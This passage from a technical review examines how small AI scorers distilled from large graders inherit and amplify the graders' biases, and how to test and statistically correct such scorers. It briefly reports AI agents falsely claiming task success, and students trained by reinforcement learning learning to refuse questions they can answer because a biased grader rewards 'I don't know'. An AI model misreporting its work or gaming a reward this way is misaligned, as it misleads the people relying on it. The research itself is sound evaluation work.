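The study doesn't show how many of GPT-4o's mistakes a scorer would copy, because the researchers used the known answers to sort right verdicts from wrong ones before training. A developer without an answer key would have to train on both. The pairs are also simpler than much of what graders are given in practice, since exactly one answer in each pair is right.

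### Small scorers and large graders in 2026

Newer scorers still do much better on some benchmarks than on others. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight scorers, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, that other teams had trained for grading. On RewardBench, where a grader chooses the better of two answers, five of them scored 88–91%, while Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model without such training, scored 84%. On JudgeBench, a set of 620 difficult pairs about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, all eight scored between 56% and 66%, and Llama scored 63%. Training for grading helped much less on these pairs, where the grader has to work out which answer is correct.

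Qian and colleagues then trained a 14-billion-parameter scorer that reached 74% on JudgeBench and 91% on RewardBench. They had several strong models discuss pairs of chatbot answers until they settled on a verdict, and trained Qwen3-14B to write such discussions by itself. As in the shelf-life study, they discarded discussions that reached the wrong verdict, here judged against human preferences. Further training on a few hundred examples from each benchmark's field raised the JudgeBench score to 78%.

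None of the graders compared with the smaller scorer is a leading commercial model. The main comparison also leaves out the untrained Qwen3-14B, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training and how much from a newer base model.

Much of a smaller scorer's accuracy could come from its base model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, includes results for three Qwen models that were prompted to grade without any special training for it. Qwen3.6-27B averaged 84.0% on JudgeBench, while an older Qwen model with 235 billion parameters averaged 77.5%. On RewardBench 2 they were nearly equal, at 76.5% and 76.1%. But Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, also a newer model, scored only 65.5% on RewardBench 2, partly because it did badly on questions with several acceptable answers. These averages may not be calculated in the same way as Qian and colleagues' scores, so small differences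 between the two studies are not meaningful. Still, a developer should test a current model of the same size without grading training before paying to train one.

Tuning can also improve a scorer much more on data like its training set than on other data. The scorer in *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares numerical summaries of texts rather than writing anything. Tuning raised its accuracy from 62% to 76% on held-out data similar to its training set. On five outside tests, the change ranged from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 6.0.

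A good score on an outside benchmark doesn't guarantee that a scorer's grades will be useful. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter reward model beat the project's large prompted graders on RewardBench 2. In early experiments, however, models trained on its scores were significantly worse, so the team went back to a large grader.

The closest comparison with recent frontier models comes from a different field. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 records of AI agents operating websites, phones and desktop computers. Three annotators judged whether each agent had completed its task, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreement. The researchers then tested 27 models as graders. On 284 hard records, the best grader scored below 70% and the average was 52%. The annotators had initially disagreed on most of these records, so some of the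 reference verdicts may be debatable. The graders' typical mistake was to accept an agent's false claim of success.

Sun and colleagues consider only a few graders reliable enough, among them Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and these are too expensive for millions of verdicts. They trained two smaller graders, with 9 and 35 billion parameters, on about 100,000 judgements without collecting new human labels. According to their cost comparison, the smaller graders come closest to the accuracy of the reliable ones, at a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the price. They lose some accuracy on the hard records, but much less than other affordable open models do.

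### Which tasks suffer most

Small scorers keep their accuracy best when they make one fixed decision about familiar kinds of output, such as whether a set of instructions has a critical failure. They also seem reliable at judging ordinary preferences between two chatbot answers, unless the better answer is much plainer than the worse one.

A smaller scorer is riskier to use for judging one particular quality. Huang and colleagues had Auto-J look for false statements in answers, summaries and dialogues. It was right 58%, 53% and 63% of the time, compared with 73%, 72% and 85% for GPT-4. The results hardly changed when the researchers removed the instruction about facts from Auto-J's prompt, so it was probably giving its usual overall grade. In detecting toxic messages, Auto-J had an F1 of only 0.52, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4, although its accuracy was 87%.

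Maths and reasoning are difficult for a small scorer because it may be unable to solve the problem itself. Outdated training data also reduced accuracy more in maths than on MMLU-Pro's knowledge questions. Small scorers may be unable to compare two strong systems, as with the COMET model trained on GPT-4o's annotations, so a developer should first test the scorer on human-graded outputs of similar quality.

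A developer can avoid some of these losses by using the small scorer only where it is confident. Huang and colleagues estimated JudgeLM's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the words it generated, and sent the least certain half of the cases to GPT-4. Average accuracy over four test sets rose from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% GPT-4 reached when grading every case.

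## Which of the strong grader's errors the smaller scorer learns

A smaller scorer mainly learns the strong grader's errors that follow a pattern it can recognise. Training tends to remove the grader's random errors, but it preserves, and sometimes worsens, errors the grader makes on one kind of output.

### Random errors fade and biases stay

The teacher's grade for an output $x$ can be written as

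$$g(x) = q(x) + b(x) + \varepsilon$$

where $q(x)$ is the output's true quality, $b(x)$ is the teacher's bias towards outputs like it, and $\varepsilon$ is a random error that averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$. If a student predicts the grade $s(x)$ and training minimises the squared error, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(s(x)-g(x))^2\right] = \left(s(x)-q(x)-b(x)\right)^2 + \sigma^2$$

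The student cannot affect $\sigma^2$, so the loss is lowest when $s(x) = q(x) + b(x)$. At that minimum, the student's scores include the strong grader's full bias but not its random error.

Suppose the teacher adds 2 points to any answer that cites a book, even an invented one, and its grades also vary randomly by about a point. Book-citing answers that deserve a 5 then get a 7 on average. A student that predicts 7 for them has the lowest possible squared-error loss, while one that predicts the correct 5 has a loss that is 4 higher, so training pushes the student to copy the teacher's error.

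A developer would get the same result by having the teacher grade each output an unlimited number of times and averaging the grades. The student needs only one grade per output because it averages over similar outputs instead.

The result assumes that the student has plenty of examples, is flexible enough to fit them, and can detect whatever the bias depends on. If the teacher's grades rely on a few hundred unrelated false facts, a small student can't predict which answers they will affect, so the resulting errors act much like noise.

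### How a partial bias becomes total

A student trained on yes-or-no verdicts can become more biased than its teacher. Suppose that all the answers in a training set are good, and that 5% of them are only one sentence long. The teacher wrongly rejects 60% of these short answers because of their length, and a random 10% of the others. An ideal student gives whichever verdict the teacher gives more often for that kind of answer, so it rejects every short answer and accepts all the others.

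| Answers | Share of all answers | Teacher wrongly rejects | Student wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 5% | 60% | 100% |
| All others | 95% | 10% | 0% |
| Together | 100% | 12.5% | 5% |

The smaller scorer is right on 95% of all answers, compared with 87.5% for the strong grader, and the two agree on 88.5%. But the smaller scorer rejects every short answer, while the strong grader accepts 40% of them.

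Whether the student learns the teacher's bias depends on whether the teacher's error rate is above or below 50%. If the teacher wrongly rejected 40% of the short answers, the ideal student would accept them all and the bias would disappear. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) formally defines this kind of student as one that outputs 1 whenever the noisy label has at least a 50% probability of being 1. The best possible classifier applies the same rule to the true label.

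The example also assumes that the student recognises short answers, finds nothing else that predicts the teacher's verdict, and has to answer yes or no. If it outputs a probability instead, it should ideally predict a 60% chance of rejection for short answers and 10% for the rest. Its bias is then no worse than the teacher's until someone applies a cut-off.

Experiments support both the hopeful and the worrying parts of this example. In *LLMaAA* (2023), small models trained on a language model's labels outperformed that model. The paper explains this by assuming a simplified teacher that is right with a fixed probability above one half, which excludes the case of the short answers. *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher* (2023) also found that students tend to settle on the teacher's cleaner labels.

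*Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) found that distillation can raise a student's overall accuracy in image classification while lowering it for some subgroups, such as classes with few examples. The paper traced the losses to teacher errors that the student had copied and amplified.

*TabAgent* (2026) describes a cheap classifier that replaces an AI agent's shortlisting component. The paper accepts that the classifier inherits the agent's biases, but argues that it doesn't amplify them, partly because it is more consistent than the agent. That argument doesn't hold in general, since the student in the table is perfectly consistent and still amplifies the bias from 60% to 100%. But the paper's advice to correct unwanted bias in the teacher's data before training is sound.

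Nobody can tell from the teacher's labels alone which patterns need correcting. The verdicts could be the same in a second training set where 60% of the short answers really are bad and the teacher is right to reject them. Any training method would then produce the same student from both sets. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves more generally that when the error rate varies with the input, nobody can guarantee a reliable classifier from noisy labels without some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

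A second student trained on the same teacher would not help either, because it would agree with the first on every short answer and both would be wrong. Kuai and colleagues warn that models that share a teacher may inherit their agreement from it in this way.

### Favouring the teacher's own answers

Many AI graders prefer their own outputs, as an earlier section described. A smaller scorer trained on a grader's verdicts can learn to prefer that grader's outputs too. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this by training Mistral-7B on GPT-4's verdicts and written feedback. The training sets often included GPT-4's own answers. For comparison, they trained the same model on GPT-3.5's verdicts and feedback about the same pairs of answers.

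Two of the tests use ordinary pairs of answers with human preferences. The third is a filtered version of OffsetBias, in which GPT-4 wrote the worse answer on purpose, for example by including false statements or straying from the topic, and another model wrote the better one. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Training set | Teacher | MT-Bench | Arena-Human | Worse answer by GPT-4 |
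|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.1 | 46.2 | 32.2 |
| AutoJ-pairwise | GPT-3.5 | 69.5 | 56.5 | 26.9 |
| AutoJ-pairwise | GPT-4 | 70.0 | 58.3 | 18.2 |
| Preference Collection | GPT-3.5 | 68.1 | 53.8 | 31.4 |
| Preference Collection | GPT-4 | 73.4 | 58.5 | 25.3 |

Smaller scorers trained on GPT-4's grades did better on the ordinary pairs than those trained on GPT-3.5's. Their lead on MT-Bench was half a point with the first training set, which could easily be chance because the test had at most 1,000 pairs, and a more convincing five points with the second. But on pairs where GPT-4 had written the worse answer, they did 6 to 9 points worse than the scorers trained on GPT-3.5's grades.

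Part of the problem existed before training. Untrained Mistral was right on only 32% of these pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing, because the bad answers are designed to look good. The students may also have learned to score polished writing higher in general, not GPT-4's in particular. Testing this would require equally polished bad answers from another model.

The student can learn the teacher's bias from its written feedback even when the verdict is correct. Of the two replies about boiling water on Mont Blanc, reply B should win because it gives the right cause. If the teacher picks B but praises its technical depth, the student learns a bad reason for the right verdict and will write the same praise about the next answer that sounds technical. In the cases Liu and colleagues examined, GPT-4's feedback stressed depth and extensive citations, and the student rewarded vivid,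 knowledgeable writing while overlooking that an answer was off topic.

When the smaller scorers were trained only on pairs that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had given the same verdict, their training data differed only in the feedback. On the OffsetBias pairs, the scorer trained on GPT-4's feedback still did worse than the one trained on GPT-3.5's, by 5.0 points with AutoJ-pairwise and 7.3 with Preference Collection. This is good evidence that the feedback passes on the bias.

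The evidence about verdicts is weaker. Liu and colleagues conclude that verdicts contribute too, because the gap is smaller when both teachers' verdicts match. The gap shrank from 8.7 points to 5.0 with AutoJ-pairwise, but only because GPT-3.5's student got worse, and it grew from 6.1 to 7.3 with Preference Collection.

### How well the AGDe-Judge repair works

Liu and colleagues' remedy, AGDe-Judge, brings in a second, cheaper model as an assistant. They tried GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B in this role. The method has three stages:

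1. Filter the verdicts. The assistant judges the same pairs as GPT-4, and an auxiliary model learns from 1,000 pairs on which the two agree. The developer then keeps only those training pairs where this auxiliary model clearly prefers the winner.
2. Rewrite the feedback. The assistant lists the serious flaws in both answers and works them into GPT-4's feedback.
3. Train the scorer on the result.

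The first stage needs a measure of "clearly". The auxiliary model is a language model that has learned to make better answers more probable. For a question $Q$ with a winning answer $r_w$ and a losing answer $r_l$, the margin is

$$t = \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(r_w \mid Q)}{p_{\text{before}}(r_w \mid Q)} - \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(r_l \mid Q)}{p_{\text{before}}(r_l \mid Q)}$$

where "before" and "after" refer to the auxiliary model's training. A margin of 5, the threshold that worked best, means that training multiplied the winner's probability by about 150 times as much as the loser's ($e^5 \approx 148$).

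With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, the repair raised accuracy on the OffsetBias pairs from 18.2% to 39.1%. Rewriting the feedback without filtering gave 33.5%, and filtering without rewriting gave 27.4%. Accuracy on MT-Bench also rose slightly, from 70.0% to 71.5%.

However, 39.1% is worse than guessing and only 7 points above untrained Mistral. The result is also sensitive to the threshold, which was 5. Accuracy on the OffsetBias pairs was 27.7% with a threshold of 0 and 23.9% with a threshold of 10.

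Simply replacing GPT-4 with a different teacher worked almost as well as AGDe-Judge on two tests. When Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B as the only teacher, the scorer got 36.0% on the OffsetBias pairs and 71.5% on MT-Bench, compared with 37.3% and 71.6% for AGDe-Judge with Qwen as the assistant. AGDe-Judge did better on other tests, such as Arena-Human (60.8% versus 56.5%). A developer who mainly worries about favouritism towards the teacher could start by trying a different teacher. The study measured favouritism towards only one teacher, GPT-4, so newer teachers may differ.

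### When the graded model had the same teacher

A scorer may also favour a chatbot trained on answers from the scorer's own teacher. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) covers a related problem with large graders. The students in that study write answers but don't grade, so the results show how a model's style reaches its students and whether the model then favours them.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers, then had the three large models compare the students' answers. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student to Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in only 40%. GPT-4o's 60% is 20% above the two judges' average of 50%. If Gemini favours its own student to the same degree, the preference leakage score for the pair is 20%.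 A score of zero means that both judges prefer each student at the same rate.

| Pair of judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The favouritism is strong in two pairs and nearly absent in the third, perhaps because GPT-4o and Llama like similar writing. The judges recognised their own students' answers at a rate around or below chance, but a small classifier trained for this identified the right student 82% of the time. When the test was repeated with Gemini 2.0, having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

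The preference also survived an extra generation of training. Li and colleagues trained a second student on the first student's answers, and the original judges still favoured the second student, with scores of 19.3% when both students learned from the same prompts and 22.3% when the prompts differed. They didn't test the most relevant case here, where the grader is itself a student of the model that wrote the training answers. Such a grader probably has some of the bias, but how much is unknown.

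Students that copied the large models' answers had a leakage score of 23.6%, compared with 5.2% for students that learned from the large models' choices between existing answers. This suggests that students pick up less of a teacher's taste from its verdicts than from its prose, which fits Liu and colleagues' findings about feedback. A scorer trained to output only a verdict might therefore inherit less favouritism than one trained to imitate its teacher's explanations, although neither study compared the two directly.

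### Twelve verdicts that cost a category

The most detailed evidence on which errors spread comes from *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026). Its student models answer short factual questions and are trained by reinforcement learning, with a grader's verdict as the reward. Because they don't grade or copy a teacher's annotations, any conclusion about distilled scorers drawn from the paper is an inference.

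The study covers 814 training runs of two student models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A student earns 1 point if the grader accepts its answer, 0 if the grader rejects it, and 0.5 for saying "I don't know". Each run used 750 training questions, and the researchers tested the student on different questions. The graders included an answer key, several open models about the students' size, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model.

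The open graders estimate the probability that an answer is correct. At the usual threshold of 0.5, they accept many wrong answers, and the students never learn to withhold answers. Yue and Vance therefore also raised the threshold. At the strictest setting, a grader accepts only about 35% of the untrained student's answers.

Llama trained with a strict Qwen grader almost entirely stopped naming the capitals of states that no longer exist. Before training, it knew 187 of these capitals in a held-out test set, and afterwards it answered "I don't know" for 98% of them. It still named the capitals of present-day countries.

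Llama had correctly answered only twelve of the training questions about capitals of former states, and the grader had rejected eleven of those answers. The grader rated "Rome" 96% likely to be the capital of the Roman Republic, but the threshold for accepting an answer was 98%. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama still correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

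To test whether the twelve verdicts were the cause, they copied a grader's verdicts on the training questions and changed only those twelve by hand. This grader was fairly lenient, accepting about as many answers as the answer key does. Llama rejected 5% of the former-state capitals in the test set when trained with all twelve answers accepted, and 90% when trained with all twelve rejected. They ran each version only three times, but the lowest result with the rejections (79%) was far above the highest without them (13%).

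The loss wasn't visible in the overall figures. Llama said "I don't know" to 6% of ordinary test questions when the twelve answers were rejected and to 8% when they were accepted.

### Students more extreme than their graders

The table compares how often a grader rejected Llama's correct answers about capitals with how often Llama refused to give those answers after training. "Lenient" again means the grader accepts as many answers as the answer key does.

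| Grader | Former states: grader rejects | Former states: Llama refuses | Present-day states: grader rejects | Present-day states: Llama refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, lenient | 44% | 7% | 11% | 0% |
| OLMo, strict | 84% | 89% | 46% | 5% |
| Gemma, strict | 63% | 91% | 12% | 1% |
| Qwen, lenient | 30% | 42% | 5% | 0% |
| Qwen, strict | 87% | 98% | 14% | 1% |

In most of these results, as in the short-answer example, rejection rates below 50% fall towards zero and rates above 50% rise towards 100%. This happens because "I don't know" earns half a point, and an answer earns more on average only if the grader accepts it more than half the time. The lenient Qwen grader is an exception, perhaps because it rejected six of the twelve training answers, a higher share than in the test set.

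The effect was weaker in the other student, Qwen2.5-7B. It usually refused fewer former-state capitals than its grader rejected, though it also refused many that the grader would have accepted. The ideal student in the derivation is therefore a limiting case that a real student may not reach.

Strictness accounts for part of the losses. Yue and Vance compared strict graders with an answer key that rejected correct answers at random, at a rate chosen so that students said "I don't know" equally often in both cases. With random rejections, Llama refused 50% of the questions about former-state capitals and Qwen refused 19%. With strict graders, Llama refused 89–98% and Qwen refused 53–82%. Random rejections don't cancel out, because they lower the expected reward for answering but leave the reward for "I don't know" unchanged.

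The researchers measured how much each error spread by dividing its effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. A ratio of zero means that the student learned the error only for the questions it had trained on.

| The grader's error | Share of the effect that spreads |
|---|---|
| Accepting wrong answers picked by an arbitrary formula | 0.01 |
| Rejecting right answers to a random half of each type of question | 0.04 |
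| Accepting wrong answers that other graders reject | 0.09 |
| A strict grader's own rejections of right answers | 0.17–0.27 |
| Accepting wrong answers because they are long | 0.67 |
| Rejecting right answers to certain types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

This result is the best support for the derivation's condition that the student must be able to detect what a bias depends on. A student can detect length and question type in any new case, but not whether a question belongs to an arbitrary list. The condition probably applies to scorers too, since they also have to generalise from the text they are given. The exact figures may not carry over, because a scorer has no option that always earns half a point.

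The smaller scorer picked up much less of a grader's knowledge than of its doubts. Even training on grades from the answer key or from Sonnet corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions, after allowing for the changes that any training causes.

### Five graders and the student's own vote

A majority vote of five graders didn't prevent the blind spot. The vote separated right from wrong answers better than its individual members did, but at the strict setting it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers. After training with this vote, Llama refused 95% of the questions about former-state capitals that it had previously answered correctly, and Qwen refused 85%. The graders came from different companies but had the same blind spot, like the AI graders in Rwanda that all missed demographic bias. A more lenient vote would have rejected only two to four of the twelve,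 but Yue and Vance didn't train with it.

A much stronger grader did prevent it. Students trained with Sonnet refused none of the capitals they had known.

The student's own answers worked nearly as well as the real answer key. Before training, Yue and Vance had the student answer each training question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, that answer became the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned credit. Across six combinations of student and dataset, students trained this way scored on average 0.2 points out of 100 below those trained with the real answer key. These students refused 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the questions about capitals of former states.

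The method works only if the student's agreement with itself is a fair sign that it is right. This was not true for Qwen on one dataset, where answers it gave 20 times in 32 were wrong more often than right, and the score was 3.4 points lower than with the answer key. Choosing a better cut-off requires some questions with known answers. Sonnet also scored 2 points higher on average than the student's own vote.

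Lyu and colleagues trained a model on the error lists it produced most consistently. The nearest equivalent for a scorer is to train it on its own most consistent verdicts. This avoids a teacher's biases but not the model's own. Untrained Mistral preferred the worse answer in two thirds of the OffsetBias pairs, and a vote among its verdicts would probably confirm that preference.

### When training makes a scorer less biased

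Fine-tuning doesn't always make biases worse. Zhou and colleagues, whose tests add a misleading feature to the worse of two answers, also tested several scorers that other teams had trained. An older group did badly, with 32% of correct verdicts flipping to wrong for JudgeLM, 39% for Auto-J and 42% for Prometheus. But Selene, a newer scorer built on Llama 3.1 8B, flipped on 24%, compared with 32% for the same Llama model without that training.

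These scorers differ in too many ways to show which differences helped, so the paper's own training experiments are more informative. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on either ordinary pairs of answers or a set that also contained altered pairs. For most of the altered pairs, GPT-4o wrote an additional bad answer with subtle errors and a tempting feature, such as great length or a confident tone. The correct verdict was therefore known in advance and did not depend on a teacher model's judgment.

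| Kind of scorer | Training | Correct verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a verdict | None | 26.9% |
| Writes a verdict | Copying GPT-4o's explanations only | 26.4% |
| Writes a verdict | Explanations, then reinforcement learning on ordinary pairs | 20.7% |
| Writes a verdict | Explanations, then reinforcement learning with altered pairs | 10.8% |
| Gives a number | Standard method, ordinary pairs | 33.3% |
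| Gives a number | Standard method, with altered pairs | 14.4% |
| Gives a number | Contrastive method, ordinary pairs | 30.4% |
| Gives a number | Contrastive method, with altered pairs | 12.2% |

For scorers that give a number, training on the altered pairs lowered the flip rate by 18 to 19 points. The contrastive method, which compares the good answer with all the bad ones at once, lowered it by only 2 to 3. Copying GPT-4o's explanations hardly helped by itself, even though they covered the same kinds of bias. Most of the improvement came from training the scorer to reach verdicts that matched reliable labels.

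The gain may partly be a new bias in the opposite direction. With altered pairs in training, the scorer that writes verdicts was right on 77.4% of the altered test pairs but only 72.1% of the original ones. The scorer that gives a number showed the same pattern with the contrastive method, at 80.5% and 75.5%. Adding a misleading feature should not make a pair easier to judge. But in the tests of style, the misleading feature is always in the worse answer, both in training and in the test, so a scorer can do well by learning that long or confident answers are bad. A developer can avoid teaching this bias by including training pairs in which the longer or more confident answer is better.

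## Testing and using the smaller scorer

Agreement with the teacher is a poor measure of a scorer's accuracy, so the developer needs new human grades and a test for the faults described in earlier sections.

### An acceptance test

1. Have people grade a random sample of outputs that played no part in training, without seeing the teacher's grades.
2. Break the results down by kind of case, and add more cases of the rare kinds.
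3. Plant errors of each type and severity in sound outputs.
4. Compare the scorer's accuracy on outputs from the teacher's model family with its accuracy on other outputs.
5. Do the same for outputs from models newer than the training data.
6. Count the errors that the scorer shares with the teacher.

In the first step, discarding outputs where the teacher disagrees with the human grade, on the assumption that the human made a mistake, can make the scorer look more accurate than it is. Suppose people pass or fail 400 outputs. The teacher gets 60 of them wrong, and the scorer gets 72 wrong, including 48 of the teacher's 60. The scorer is right on 328 of the 400, or 82%. If the developer discards the 60 disputed outputs, the scorer is right on 316 of the remaining 340, or 93%, because all 48 errors it copied from the teacher have been removed.

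A random sample also gives little information about rare kinds of case. A kind that makes up 1 case in 40 yields about 10 items in a sample of 400. If the scorer gets all 10 wrong, its overall accuracy falls by only 2.5 points, which is easy to miss. The developer should therefore collect extra cases of each kind that matters, and weight the results by how common each kind is when calculating overall accuracy.

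Even a scorer that makes no errors on 60 cases of one kind could still have a true error rate of about 5% on such cases, since a scorer with that rate has a $0.95^{60} \approx 4.6\%$ chance of getting all 60 right. As a rule of thumb, zero errors in $n$ cases rules out error rates above about $3/n$, so the developer needs about 300 cases to rule out error rates above 1%.

Testing the scorer on planted errors takes less work because the developer already knows the right verdict. The scorer should grade each output with and without the error, since a low grade doesn't show that it detected the error if the correct version gets the same grade. It also helps to include harmless changes, such as a longer but still correct explanation. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) borrows this distinction from software testing, where some changes should leave the result the same and others should shift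 it in a known direction.

For the fourth and fifth steps, the developer should compare the scorer's grades with human grades rather than with each other, because newer models may write better answers. Retraining the scorer may still be worthwhile, since Singh and colleagues found that scorers trained on weaker models' answers were less accurate on stronger models' answers. But with 200 outputs in each group and accuracy near 85%, chance alone can easily produce a 7-point gap in accuracy between the groups.

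The count in the last step shows how many of the scorer's errors the teacher could later correct. In the example, both were wrong on 48 outputs, compared with about 11 if their errors had been independent. Checking the scorer's grades against the teacher's can therefore correct at most the 24 errors that only the scorer made. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, methods that adapt to such overlaps need about 100 trusted labels, and a consistent bias in those labels can still distort the estimate.

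### Correcting a pass rate

A scorer with known error rates can still give a fair estimate of how many outputs are good. Suppose it passes 70% of a chatbot's answers, and the acceptance test showed that it passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If $\theta$ is the true share of good answers, then

$$0.70 = 0.90\,\theta + 0.30\,(1-\theta)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{0.70 - 0.30}{0.90 - 0.30} \approx 0.67$$

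Suppose a grader passes 700 of 1,000 answers, and tests show that it passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. Then about 667 of the answers are good, of which 600 pass, and 333 are bad, of which 100 pass. This correction for the grader's errors is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and epidemiologists have used it since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI graders and adds confidence intervals that allow for uncertainty in the error rates.

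That uncertainty is considerable. If the 30% comes from 60 bad answers, its standard error is about 6 points. A rate of 24% would give a corrected figure of 70%, and 36% would give 63%. The denominator, 0.60 here, is called Youden's J, and the smaller it is, the more the correction magnifies any mistake in the error rates.

### When error rates differ between systems

The correction can make a comparison worse if the scorer's error rates differ between the two systems. Suppose the error rates above come from chatbot A's answers, but chatbot B writes more persuasive bad answers and the scorer passes 45% of them.

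| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 67% | 60% |
| Passed by the scorer | 70% | 72% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 67% | 70% |
| Corrected with its own error rates | 67% | 60% |

Using A's rates for both chatbots makes B appear 3 points ahead when it is actually 7 points behind. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that high overall accuracy does not prevent this bias, because the bias depends on the difference between the scorer's errors on the two systems.

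*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this happening with real models. Two large AI graders judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice questions. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected difference ran from −49 to −19 points, entirely below zero, so the wrong ranking looked statistically significant.

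Youden's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so the grader could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. This difference was a warning against using the same correction for both models. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between them with a confidence interval. But a small difference doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe. In maths, the difference in J could have been due to chance and the models were only 0.3 points apart, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

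Using separate error rates for each model solves the problem in principle, but estimating them requires more human labels. In biology, this method gave an estimate close to zero with an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful. Kim and colleagues nevertheless advise checking every combination of model and grader against known answers. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) suggests reporting a range instead of a single figure when the human labels don't cover the system in question.

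### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposes another method, which corrects the scorer's average grade directly, without using error rates. People grade a random sample of the same system's outputs. The developer then calculates the average of human grade minus scorer grade on that sample and adds it to the scorer's average over all the outputs.

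Suppose the scorer passes 70% of 10,000 answers. People grade another 400 from the same chatbot and pass 67% of them, while the scorer passes 71% of the same 400. The scorer was 4 points too lenient there, so the estimated pass rate for the 10,000 is 70 − 4 = 66%.

If the scorer is poor, this can be less precise than using the 400 human grades alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore gives the scorer's contribution a weight $\lambda$:

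$$\hat\theta = 67\% + \lambda\,(70\% - 71\%)$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method, and setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves the scorer out. The best $\lambda$ depends on how closely the scorer's verdicts follow the human ones. With the error rates in the earlier example, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.6, which gives 66.4%.

In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was three times the true lead, and its interval didn't include the true value. In maths, its estimate was within about a point of the true value.

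### How many human labels the corrections save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved an upper limit on what such corrections can achieve. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the grader's yes-or-no verdicts and the human ones, the grader's verdicts can be worth at most as much as multiplying the number of human labels by

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

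In the running example, $\rho^2$ is about 0.38, so the factor is 1.6. The 400 human grades, combined with any number of scorer verdicts, give at most the precision of about 646 human grades alone.

Their main theorem covers graders that agree with the human labels no more often than the tested system is right. For these graders, $\rho^2$ cannot exceed 0.5, so they can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. The condition is easy to meet when the tested system is good. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, the theorem applies even to a grader that agrees with the human labels 88% of the time.

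In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations, AI grading reduced the number of labels needed by less than half, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the system it grades can make a set of labels as useful as one up to four times its size, rather than twice. Dorner and colleagues mention larger savings as a possibility for tasks where judging is much easier than answering, and for tasks with plenty of data for training a specialised grader. A distilled scorer might achieve such savings, but only if it is much better at judging than the tested system is at answering.

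The theorem applies only to estimates without bias. Shen and colleagues, in a paper from April 2026, accept a little bias in return for less random error. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, estimates three numbers together: the system's failure rate $\theta$, the share $t$ of failures that the grader flags, and the share $f$ of sound outputs that it flags by mistake. It chooses the values that make the observed labels most probable by maximising

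$$\sum_{a,b} n_{ab}\log P(a,b) + m_1 \log F + m_0 \log(1-F), \qquad F = f + (t-f)\,\theta$$

$n_{ab}$ counts the outputs with human verdict $a$ and grader verdict $b$, and $P(a,b)$ is the probability of that combination. $m_1$ and $m_0$ count the flagged and unflagged outputs that have a grader verdict but no human verdict.

The constraint keeps $t$ and $f$ within plausible intervals, which Shen and colleagues calculate from the human-labelled outputs. For example, if the grader flagged 24 of 30 known failures, $t$ must lie between roughly 70% and 86%. Without the constraint, the method can produce unrealistic error rates when the sample is small.

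Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods, roughly the improvement expected from 10% more human labels. A version that estimates error rates separately for different levels of grader confidence lowered mean squared error by up to about 30%, mostly when human labels were scarce. But if the intervals are wrong, grading more outputs doesn't remove the bias. When failures are rare, a wrong interval for false alarms causes the most bias. The method also handles only yes-or-no verdicts.

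### Ranking, flagging and training

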